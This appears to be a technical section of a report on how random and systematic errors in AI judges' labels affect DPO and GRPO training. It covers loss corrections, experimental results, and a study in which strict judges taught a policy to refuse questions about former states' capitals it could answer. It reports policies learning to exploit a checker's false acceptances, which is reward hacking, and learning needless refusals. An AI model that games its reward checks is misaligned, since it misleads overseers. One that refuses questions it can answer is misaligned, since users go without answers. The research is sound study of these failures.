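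If the two answers were equally good, the share of $n$ labels favouring $y_1$ would vary by chance with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For a lean of 0.18 to stand out from that variation as clearly as a lean of 0.30, we need $(0.30/0.18)^2 = 1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many labels.

| Flip rate | Remaining share of the lean | Pairs needed for the same signal |
|---|---|---|
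| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

The effect of random errors grows slowly at first and then very fast as the flip rate rises. Real datasets may lie in the middle of the table. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects figures from earlier work and puts the usual flip rate at 20% to 40%. Those figures count every disagreement with a reference label as an error, so they include differences of taste.

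The formula also helps a developer decide how to use extra calls to the judge. If a clean label is worth 1, a label with a 20% flip rate is worth $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Taking the majority of three independent votes on the same pair lowers the flip rate to 10.4%, so that label is worth 0.63. Single labels on three different pairs are worth 1.08 in total. Labeling new pairs is therefore the better use of the calls, unless the answers are hard to produce.

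Flips also limit how strongly a trained policy prefers the better response. The plain notice follows the instruction and the polished one doesn't, so the correct label always favours the plain one and $p = 1$. With clean labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy widens the score gap between the two. With a flip rate of 20%, the average loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference for the plain notice is 0.8, which is a score gap of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. The policy still ranks the notices correctly, but with a limited gap. This assumes that the policy learns what many pairs have in common. A training set usually contains each pair once, with one label, and a large model that trains on it for long enough can memorise the wrong labels too.

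When $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is negative, and training on more data reinforces the opposite of what the developer wants. One of the AlpacaFarm reward models that Zeng and colleagues tested was right on only 31% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs. If we treat its errors as random flips, $\varepsilon$ is 0.69 and the factor is −0.38. An answer that should win 80% of the time would then win 39% of the time, and more labels would make the wrong order look more certain. This is only an illustration, because the reward model's errors on those pairs were systematic. It also did better than chance on the natural pairs, so its labels would not reverse the preference everywhere.

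### Conservative and robust DPO

A developer who knows the flip rate can build it into the loss. Let $\ell_+$ be the DPO loss on a pair with the label as given, and $\ell_-$ the loss with the label reversed. In 2023 Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO, which mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_+ + \varepsilon\,\ell_-$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this loss is lowest on every pair at a gap of 1.39. Training therefore doesn't push the policy to become more certain than that about any single label, which protects against memorising labels.

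Conservative DPO doesn't undo the flips, though. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan point out in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) that the conservative loss on noisy labels differs, on average, from the ordinary loss on clean ones. The conservative loss gives the correct direction a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ when the label is correct, which has probability $1-\varepsilon$, and a weight of $\varepsilon$ when the label has flipped. The average weight on the correct direction is $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, or 0.68 at a flip rate of 20%. Conservative DPO on these labels therefore has the same average loss as plain DPO on labels with a flip rate of 32%.

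Their own method, robust DPO, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_+ - \varepsilon\,\ell_-}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At one point in training, the DPO loss on the two lift notices is 0.47 with the correct label and 0.97 with the label reversed. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the robust loss is 0.31 if the label is correct and 1.14 if it has flipped. The label is correct 80% of the time and flipped 20% of the time, so the robust loss averages 0.47, the same as the DPO loss with clean labels. This equality holds for any pair and any $\varepsilon$ below one half.

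Under simplifying assumptions about the policy, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as plain DPO on clean data, the same factor as in the table. The robust loss on a single pair can also fall without limit, whether or not the label is right, because $\ell_+$ approaches zero while $\ell_-$ keeps growing as the policy becomes more certain of the label. The proof avoids this by assuming that the policy's weights stay within fixed bounds. In practice, a developer would have to limit the fall by stopping training early enough.

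One experiment tested robust DPO on continuing film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the gold standard, and the training set had 10,000 pairs, 40% of them with flipped labels. After 1,000 steps, GPT-2 Large trained with plain DPO had an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Conservative DPO lowered the score to 0.83, while robust DPO raised it to 0.99. When the researchers instead used the same corrections to train a reward model and then optimised a policy against it, both corrections helped. The conservative version raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust version raised it to 0.94. The researchers knew the true error rate because they had flipped the labels themselves, whereas a developer using a judge's labels has to estimate it.

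### If the estimate is wrong

Suppose the true flip rate is $\varepsilon$ and the developer assumes $a$. The average robust loss then works out to

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon-a)\,\ell_{\text{correct}} + (\varepsilon-a)\,\ell_{\text{wrong}}}{1-2a}$$

where $\ell_{\text{correct}}$ is the loss under the correct label and $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ the loss under the wrong one. With a true rate of 20% and an assumed rate of 10%, the weights are 0.875 and 0.125, so the correction is incomplete and training proceeds as if 12.5% of labels were flipped. With an assumed rate of 30%, the weights are 1.25 and −0.25. The negative weight rewards the policy for making the wrong label look ever less likely, even on close pairs where some doubt is appropriate. Guessing too low leaves some noise in, and guessing too high makes the policy overconfident.

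Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, which means training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out pairs. A more direct way is to have people relabel a sample. If they find 40 wrong labels among 200, the true error rate is plausibly between 15% and 26%, which is precise enough to be useful.

A single flip rate can still be wrong for most pairs. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that labellers' mistakes depend on what they are labelling, so they let the flip rate $\varepsilon$ vary from pair to pair. If a judge flips 5% of clear pairs and 35% of close ones, and there are equal numbers of each, the average is 20%. Correcting every pair for 20% overcorrects the clear pairs and leaves the close ones with an effective flip rate of 25%. Their method estimates a rate for each pair from features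 such as the lengths of the answers. It ignores a pair if the estimated rate is 50%, and trains on the reversed label if the rate is higher. However, errors that depend on the answers are not random in the sense used here, and the method can help only with patterns that its chosen features capture.

### What flips did to DPO in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of flipped labels on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering in a dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter model, used as the gold standard, labelled pairs of answers from a small policy with 770 million parameters. The team flipped between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained the policy with DPO. The larger model then judged how often the trained policy's answers beat those of the starting model.

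Raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the flip rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45%, where the policy won more than half the time, but did harm at 50%. One would expect the steeper decline because flips multiply the number of pairs needed by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, and this factor quadruples between 30% and 40%.

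They also tried two kinds of error in which close pairs flip more often than clear ones. At the same flip rate, these did about as much harm as random flips, but filtering worked better against them. Dropping every pair on which the gold standard was less than 80% confident removed over half of the data but still improved the policy, because the wrong labels were concentrated in the dropped pairs. With random flips, the same filter didn't improve quality, since the wrong labels are spread evenly and the flip rate among the remaining pairs stays the same. The improvement is an optimistic estimate, because the filter used the gold standard's confidence, which a developer doesn't have.

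In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), Wu, Xie and colleagues compared several versions of DPO on about 170,000 dialogues. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small model by today's standards, and measured how often it ranked the two answers in a test pair correctly. Their own version, Dr. DPO, needs no estimate of the flip rate. By default, it weights each pair by the probability that the policy currently assigns to the label, so a label given 0.9 counts nine times as much as one given 0.1.

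| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so plain DPO kept 38% of its advantage over guessing at a flip rate of 40%, although the labels kept only 20% of their original lean toward the preferred answer. Accuracy fell less than the lean because it depends only on which answer ranks higher, and that order can stay the same when the gap between the answers shrinks. Conservative DPO was almost exactly as accurate as plain DPO, at 63.5% without flips and 55.3% at a flip rate of 40%.

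Robust DPO recovered only about two of the eight points that plain DPO lost, far less than on film reviews. Human preferences in dialogue are harder to learn than positive tone, and the original labels already contained errors. The team also had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% without flips to 61.7% with 40% of labels flipped. Wrong labels are unlikely to have improved the policy, so differences of a few points in these win rates probably mean little.

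More recent results without added label flips raise a doubt about why the corrections work. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained four models on safety preferences. Conservative DPO had a lower win rate than plain DPO on three of them, with the largest gap, 9.7 points, on Llama 3 8B. Robust DPO had a higher win rate than plain DPO on all four. On Llama 3 8B, its win rate was 82.1%, compared with 69.2% for plain DPO.

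Such a large gain need not come from repairing flipped labels. At any point in training, robust DPO pushes the policy toward the label harder than plain DPO by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, while conservative DPO pushes less hard by $\varepsilon$. On a task where the starting model often gives unsafe answers and needs to change a lot, a stronger push may help even if every label is correct. A fair test of the correction would compare it with plain DPO trained for longer or at a higher learning rate.

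### Random errors in yes-or-no rewards

When a judge passes or fails each answer, its two kinds of error can have different rates. Let $f_a$ be the false acceptance rate, the share of failing answers that it passes, and $f_r$ the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that it fails. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, a correct answer earns $1-f_r$ on average and a failing one earns $f_a$. The difference between them is

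$$J = 1 - f_a - f_r$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any reward that all answers share, so a fraction $J$ of the true difference between a correct and a failing answer remains. A judge that passes 30% of failing answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has a $J$ of $1 - 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.6$. If both error rates equal $\varepsilon$, $J$ is $1-2\varepsilon$, the same factor as for preference pairs.

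$J$ also equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it can be calculated from many tests of judges. The judge that finds half of the failures has a balanced accuracy of 70% and a $J$ of 0.4. The judge that always answers "met" has a $J$ of 0. Llama 3.1 8B had a balanced accuracy of 51.6% on research reports in the tests by Peng and colleagues, so its $J$ was only 0.03.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to GRPO over time. In the simplest version of their model, the share $w$ of the policy's answers that are wrong changes at the rate

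$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, the policy drifts without learning. Below zero, wrong answers take over. As long as $J$ is positive, the model predicts that errors slow training down without changing where it ends, and a judge with a $J$ of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

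To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They judged the answers with unit tests, then altered the results at random, separately for each answer. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
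| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the prediction in every row, but the collapse at a $J$ of −0.1 was larger than the equation predicts. That value should push the policy more weakly than a $J$ of 0.3, yet the model lost nearly all of its ability in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that this is partly because answers that ran past the length limit got no reward, which may have added false rejections as the policy's answers grew longer.

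The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. The equation can explain this through $\sigma$. When few answers are correct, a judge that never accepts a wrong answer gives almost every answer a 0, so $\sigma$ is small and the rare pass has a large effect. At the model's starting accuracy, the push is about 2.3 times as strong with false rejections alone as with false acceptances alone. By the same arithmetic, false acceptances alone give the stronger push once most answers are correct, so a policy that already meets most requirements may lose more from random false rejections.

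The experiment doesn't settle whether errors only slow learning or also lower the final accuracy. All the noisy runs with a positive $J$ were still behind the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues don't claim to know where they would have ended. They also left out the penalty for straying from the starting model, and with that penalty even the theory predicts that errors lower the final accuracy. The best policy under the older procedure's objective multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.25$ and a model that starts at 50%, training reaches 98% correct answers with a perfect judge and 88% with a judge whose $J$ is 0.5. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these numbers but not the direction of the effect. Longer training would not close the gap, because the penalty offsets a weaker reward sooner.

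*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects rewards in much the same way as robust DPO corrects the loss. Its backward correction needs both error rates and amounts to replacing a reward $r$ with $(r - f_a)/J$, which averages 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a failing one. For the judge with a $J$ of 0.6, a pass becomes 1.17 and a fail becomes −0.5. GRPO would cancel this change, because standardising a group's rewards removes any constant that was added or multiplied. Gupta and Joshi therefore note that the correction has to come after that step. The forward correction from Cai, Wang and colleagues needs only the false rejection rate, which a system can estimate during training by sending some of the rejected answers to a second judge. With real checkers instead of artificial errors, the gains over uncorrected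 rewards were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Flips shared by a whole group of answers

$J$ doesn't capture how errors are distributed among the answers that GRPO compares. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied this distribution while keeping the error rate fixed. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 short Python problems, with three unit tests per problem and 16 answers per group. An answer's reward was the share of tests it passed, much like the share of requirements met on a checklist. They flipped 10% of the test results in four ways. The table gives the average reward on 90 held-out problems after training, calculated from the true test results.

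| What one flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for all 16 answers | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for all 16 answers | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One result for one answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping a whole group together did not measurably lower scores, while flipping answers separately lowered them by 2 to 5 points. Several of these figures come from only one or two runs, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain, but separate flips did worse for both models.

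$J$ is 0.8 in all four cases. The difference comes from how GRPO compares answers within a group. If every reward $r$ in a group becomes $1-r$, every advantage changes sign and keeps its size. The group then pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, but this happens only 10% of the time, so on average 80% of the correct push remains.

The contrast is clearest when all 16 answers fail every test. With correct rewards they tie, so the policy learns nothing. Flipping the whole group gives every answer a 1, so they still tie. If each answer's results flip separately, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 16 gets a reward of 1. When exactly one does, its advantage is +3.9 and the others get −0.26, so training strongly reinforces a failing answer. When all 16 answers are correct, which becomes common as the policy improves, separate flips can likewise make training strongly penalize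 a correct answer.

Plesner and colleagues also raised the rate of whole-group flips. Qwen3 8B's average score over two late checkpoints stayed within 1 point of clean training up to a flip rate of 20% and within about 2 points at 30%. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the data don't rule out a noticeable loss. At 40%, the best score in each run averaged 8 points lower than with clean rewards, and at 50% it was 30 points lower. Even at 50%, it was higher than before training (0.60 against 0.49), partly because the penalty for answers without a properly marked code block was never flipped, so the model kept learning the format.

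The paper's title is broader than its experiment can support for model judges. The experiment drew new flips each time a problem came up, so a group with reversed rewards would usually get correct ones on the next pass. A model judge's errors tend to recur, and a judge as stable as GPT-5 mini will probably misread the same requirement on every pass. A judge is also unlikely to reverse its verdict on all 16 answers at once. If it misses an apology in one notice and catches it in another, its errors are closer to the kind that harms training.

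### Why studies disagree about how much noise is tolerable

Estimates of the tolerable flip rate range from below 10% to above 40%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each experiment flipped. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of imperfect checkers, describe one by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in a mathematics training set. Qwen2.5-7B's test score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Each flip covered all the answers to a question, which is the less harmful kind of error in the tests by Plesner and colleagues, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of errors on single answers.

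The effect of random errors also depends on the model. In the same study by Lv and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The theory assumes that the policy's probabilities shift smoothly, but a real model can become unstable before the errors average out.

Training settings account for another part. El Mansouri and colleagues, also in the survey, found that independent label flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes and penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. With either setting, slower learning leads to a lower final score. They had also turned off clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring it in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

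A DPO dataset keeps the same wrong labels throughout training, so every pass over the data repeats them. In most of the GRPO experiments, the policy writes new answers each time, so the errors fall on different answers and have more chance to cancel out. Results from GRPO may therefore overstate the error rate that training on a fixed set of preference pairs can tolerate.

Some studies use "noise" for errors that aren't random. Zhu and Kang, who call noisy data destructive in their title, replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. This lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. The forward correction failed on these errors even with the true error rates, because it assumes that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected.

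A model's benchmark score can improve even when the rewards contain no information. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers still dispute the cause. Some suspect that the model had already seen the test, because it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from their first 60%. With such a model and test, almost any flip rate looks harmless. Researchers can check for this by including a run with a $J$ of 0, in which the rewards contain no information. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, that run gained 0.6 points, compared with 8 points for correct rewards, so most of the improvement with correct rewards came from the rewards themselves.

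## Systematic errors and what the trained model learns from them

More data can make up for random errors, but not for systematic ones. A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or the answer, and the policy can learn that feature.

Two judges can each label 80% of preference pairs correctly but make different kinds of errors. A random judge errs on 20% of pairs, whatever the answers look like. A length judge always picks the longer answer, so it is 80% accurate only when the better answer is longer in 80% of pairs. Its correct labels and its errors therefore both favor the longer answer.

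| Rule a policy might learn | Fits the random judge's labels | Fits the length judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the answer that follows the instruction better | 80% | 80% |
| Prefer the longer answer | 68% | 100% |

Both judges have the same accuracy, so the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is 0.6 for both. But instruction following explains the random judge's labels better than length does, while length explains the length judge's labels perfectly.

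A small reward model shows what training does with them. Suppose it gives weight $a$ to following the instruction better and weight $b$ to being longer. Under Bradley-Terry, it predicts that the better answer wins with probability

$$P = \begin{cases}\sigma(a+b) & \text{if the better answer is longer}\\ \sigma(a-b) & \text{if the better answer is shorter}\end{cases}$$

With the random judge, both probabilities should be 0.8, which gives $a = 1.39$ and $b = 0$. The errors make the model less certain, but it gives no weight to length. With the length judge, the probabilities should be 1 and 0. Training raises $b$ without limit while $a$ levels off at about 0.7, so the model eventually ranks every pair by length. Repeated votes lower the random judge's error rate but leave the length judge's at 20%.

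The length judge's accuracy also changes with what the policy writes, while the random judge's stays at 80%. Among short lift notices, the longer one may well be better because it includes the hours. Once training has lengthened the notices to 40 words, the longer one is more likely to break the word limit. If the longer notice is better in only 40% of pairs, the length judge's accuracy is 40% and $1-2\varepsilon$ is −0.2.

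No judge tested for length bias was this extreme, and some recent ones penalised padding. A partial preference for length has a similar but weaker effect, and it is hardest to remove when longer answers are usually better.

### Flipping labels by length

In *Learning Where It Matters* (February 2026), Cho, Kim and Kim compared random label flips with flips that depended on answer length. They used Pythia 2.8B and the dialogues Wu and colleagues had used to test Dr. DPO, a version of DPO built for noisy labels. In the length condition, they chose which labels to flip so that shorter answers won more often. The table shows how often the trained policy correctly ranked the two answers in a test pair.

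| Labels flipped | Random: plain DPO | Random: Dr. DPO | By length: plain DPO | By length: Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 54.3% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% |

Dr. DPO beat plain DPO at every rate of random flips. With length flips, it fell below both plain DPO and the 50% expected from guessing once 20% or more of the labels were flipped. This is probably because Dr. DPO gives more weight to labels to which the policy already assigns high probability. Randomly flipped labels usually get low probability, but a policy that has begun to learn "shorter is better" assigns high probability to length-flipped labels, so Dr. DPO gives them more weight.

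Plain DPO also did badly. At a flip rate of 10%, it lost almost all of its advantage over guessing. Its score was slightly higher at 20% than at 10%, so individual figures may be off by a few points. Cho and colleagues also tested their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking can be reversed by a small change to the policy's parameters. It did best at 20% and 30%, but at 40% it scored 52.0%, the same as plain DPO. None of the three methods worked well with a large number of length flips.

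Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in simulated robots that learned to walk or run from comparisons of their movements. They made wrong labels more likely for certain movements, for instance when two movements were nearly alike. A method that filters out random errors often did worse on these labels than methods with no filter. But some feature-based errors were easier to filter than random ones, such as errors tied to how hard one robot's joints pushed. The harm therefore depends not only on whether errors are tied to a feature, but also on whether the wrong labels fit a pattern that the model is likely to learn.

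### The structure of errors and their rate

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this for yes-or-no rewards. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo3 7B on sums with decimals, where a program can check every answer, and added errors to the program's verdicts.

Random errors mostly delayed learning. False rejections tied to a common format had the same effect, because the policy soon stopped using that format and then received mostly correct rewards. Systematic false acceptances did more damage, because they reward a policy for failing answers and it can learn to trigger them. Accuracy then levelled off below the result of clean training in some runs and collapsed in others.

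In one of the runs that levelled off, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, so the policy had little to learn from. A run collapsed when the behaviour that earned false acceptances also produced wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy got 85.6% of sums correct after clean training, 64.3% in a run that levelled off, and 0.6% in one that collapsed.

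The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Some runs collapsed even though the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at first. In one comparison, a checker with a higher error rate caused only a plateau, while a related checker with fewer errors caused a collapse. The formula for $J$, the share of the reward signal that survives random errors, can't capture this because it treats the error rates as fixed while the policy changes.

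In their October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. The structure determines whether training slows, levels off or collapses, while the rate affects how much is lost within each outcome. They also describe systematic errors that do little harm because the policy can't exploit them. In one study, programming tests that passed some faulty programs raised the reward during training by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

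The conclusion explains many conflicts between studies, but the evidence for it is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, whose experiment used one kind of arithmetic problem and errors the researchers designed. The survey also deals mainly with checkers that pass or fail single answers, so the length flips are more direct evidence for preference pairs.

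### What spreads from training questions to new ones

A policy can learn a judge's error by memorising that one answer to one question earned a reward, or by learning a pattern that it applies to new questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, November 2026) separated the two in 814 training runs.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the judge would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, with a penalty for diverging from the starting model. They tested the models on about 750 other questions.

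The main judges were five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which saw the question and the answer but no reference answer. Each estimated the probability that the answer was correct. With a passing threshold of 0.5, the judges accepted many wrong answers and the policies rarely learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore also raised the threshold until a judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At the 35% setting, one judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it had given that answer a 96% probability of being correct.

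Judges' errors about single answers barely carry over to new questions. One test used an arbitrary rule, with no pattern a model could detect, that accepted 35% of all possible wrong answers. After training, the rule accepted 83% to 85% of the policies' wrong answers to training questions, so the policies had learned which wrong answers it accepted. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, the rate expected by chance. Real judges gave a similar result. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions only 3 points more often.

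Correct verdicts about single answers generalize just as little to new questions. Yue and Vance compared the trained policies with a simple procedure that samples 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and abstains on the questions where those answers agree least. Policies trained with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, were no better than this procedure at choosing which questions to answer. The information from the key or the better-informed judge led to about one extra corrected answer per hundred new questions.

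### How eleven rejections removed a category

A judge's errors about a kind of question did spread. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, but the judge Qwen3.5-9B, at its 35% setting, rejected 11 of those 12.

To test the effect, Yue and Vance wrote questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it answered "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about those 187 former states but only 1% of those about the present-day ones.

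When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", 94% of the model's answers to the questions it had refused were correct. Training had changed when the model would answer but left its knowledge of the capitals almost intact.

Strictness alone caused some of the loss. Yue and Vance also trained Llama with the answer key plus random rejections, enough that it abstained as often overall as it did with the judges. It then refused to answer 50% of the questions about former capitals it had known, compared with 89% to 98% under four judges. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 19% with random rejections and 53% to 82% with the judges.

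A further experiment shows that the few verdicts on former capitals caused most of the difference. The researchers copied another judge's rejections onto the training questions, then set the verdicts on the 12 correct answers by hand and changed nothing else.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Former capitals Llama refused | Former capitals Qwen2.5-7B refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
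| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The 0.5 reward for "I don't know" helps explain why four rejections of correct answers were enough for Llama. Llama had answered 5 of the 17 training questions wrongly, and a strict judge rejects nearly all wrong answers. With four correct answers also rejected, answering this kind of question earned an average reward of about 8/17, or 0.47. This is slightly less than the reward for abstaining, so a policy that treats all such questions alike gets more reward by refusing to answer them.

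The effect also appeared with a more lenient judge. With rejections copied from a judge that accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when all 12 training answers passed and 90% when all 12 failed. In both cases it abstained on less than a tenth of the ordinary test questions. When real judges used this more lenient setting, two of the four caused Llama to stop answering about 40% of the questions about former capitals, though single runs ranged from 10% to 68%.

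The policy also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than the judge did. At its strictest setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused to answer 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. It refused most of the questions about former states for which the judge would have accepted its answers.

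Training with strict judges concentrated the policies' refusals on certain kinds of question, which the overall scores did not show. Per 100 new questions, these policies refused 25.5 whose answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections.

Taking the majority verdict of five judges didn't fix the fault. Yue and Vance kept the panel equally strict, and it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers. After training with this panel, the policies refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals. Judges from different developers had rejected many of the same correct answers, so voting couldn't remove those errors. A more lenient panel would have rejected 2 to 4 of the 12, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

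The loss extended beyond capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama refused to give 83% of the answers it had been sure of, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

### A preference for long answers

Policies also carried the form of rewarded answers over to new questions. In one set of runs, the answer key also accepted 80% of wrong answers that had at least five words, and the trained policies gave longer answers to new questions in all 8 runs. A policy can apply a rule about length to any question, unlike a wrong capital, which is useful for only one.

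To compare different errors on one scale, Yue and Vance divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A value of 0 means the error had no effect on new questions, and 1 means it affected them as much as it affected the training questions.

| Error in the rewards | Share of the effect that spread |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers by an arbitrary rule | 0.01 |
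| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejecting the same correct answers as a real judge | 0.26 |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejecting most correct answers to certain types of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

An error spreads more when the model can more easily recognise the feature behind it. A judge's real rejections spread to an intermediate degree, presumably because they only partly follow a recognisable pattern.

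Such spreading isn't always harmful. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama answered one set of questions in full sentences. Its answers were about twice as long as before, and it correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. Writing fuller answers seems to have helped it recall the facts.

The researchers also tried training without a judge. They took 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy and accepted the most common answer if it appeared at least 20 times. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of policy and dataset, this worked about as well on average as training with the answer key (0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale), and the policies refused only 9% to 11% of the former capitals. It did clearly worse in one combination, where the policy often repeated the same wrong answer. Training with Claude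 Sonnet 5.5 as judge caused no loss of capitals and scored 2 points higher than training with the policy's own vote.

### What may carry over to instruction following

The task in these runs is factual recall. In instruction following, a policy asked for a lift notice doesn't usually get half the reward for declining, so a judge's errors are unlikely to appear as refusals. The runs also used small policies and a penalty that held them close to their starting point. Without the penalty, many more answers changed, and accuracy on new questions fell by about half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge.

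Yue and Vance looked for the same pattern in open-ended requests. They had two judges score answers to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests, expecting wrong rejections to cluster in certain categories. The rejections didn't cluster, so the researchers didn't train a model, which left the question open.

The result on length is the most likely to carry over to other tasks, because a policy can lengthen a notice as easily as an answer about a capital. The same should be true of headings, bullet points and tone, which also affect many judges' verdicts.

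Errors on one type of requirement could have the same effect as the errors on former capitals. If a judge wrongly rejects most notices that suit elderly residents, the policy may stop adapting its tone for such readers, even in cases the judge would have passed. But the policy lost the former capitals because of false rejections, and judges' main weakness on checklists is accepting failures. If a notice must not apologize and the judge passes every apology, the policy has no reason to avoid them. The policy will then probably never learn that requirement, and an average over all requirements could hide the failure.

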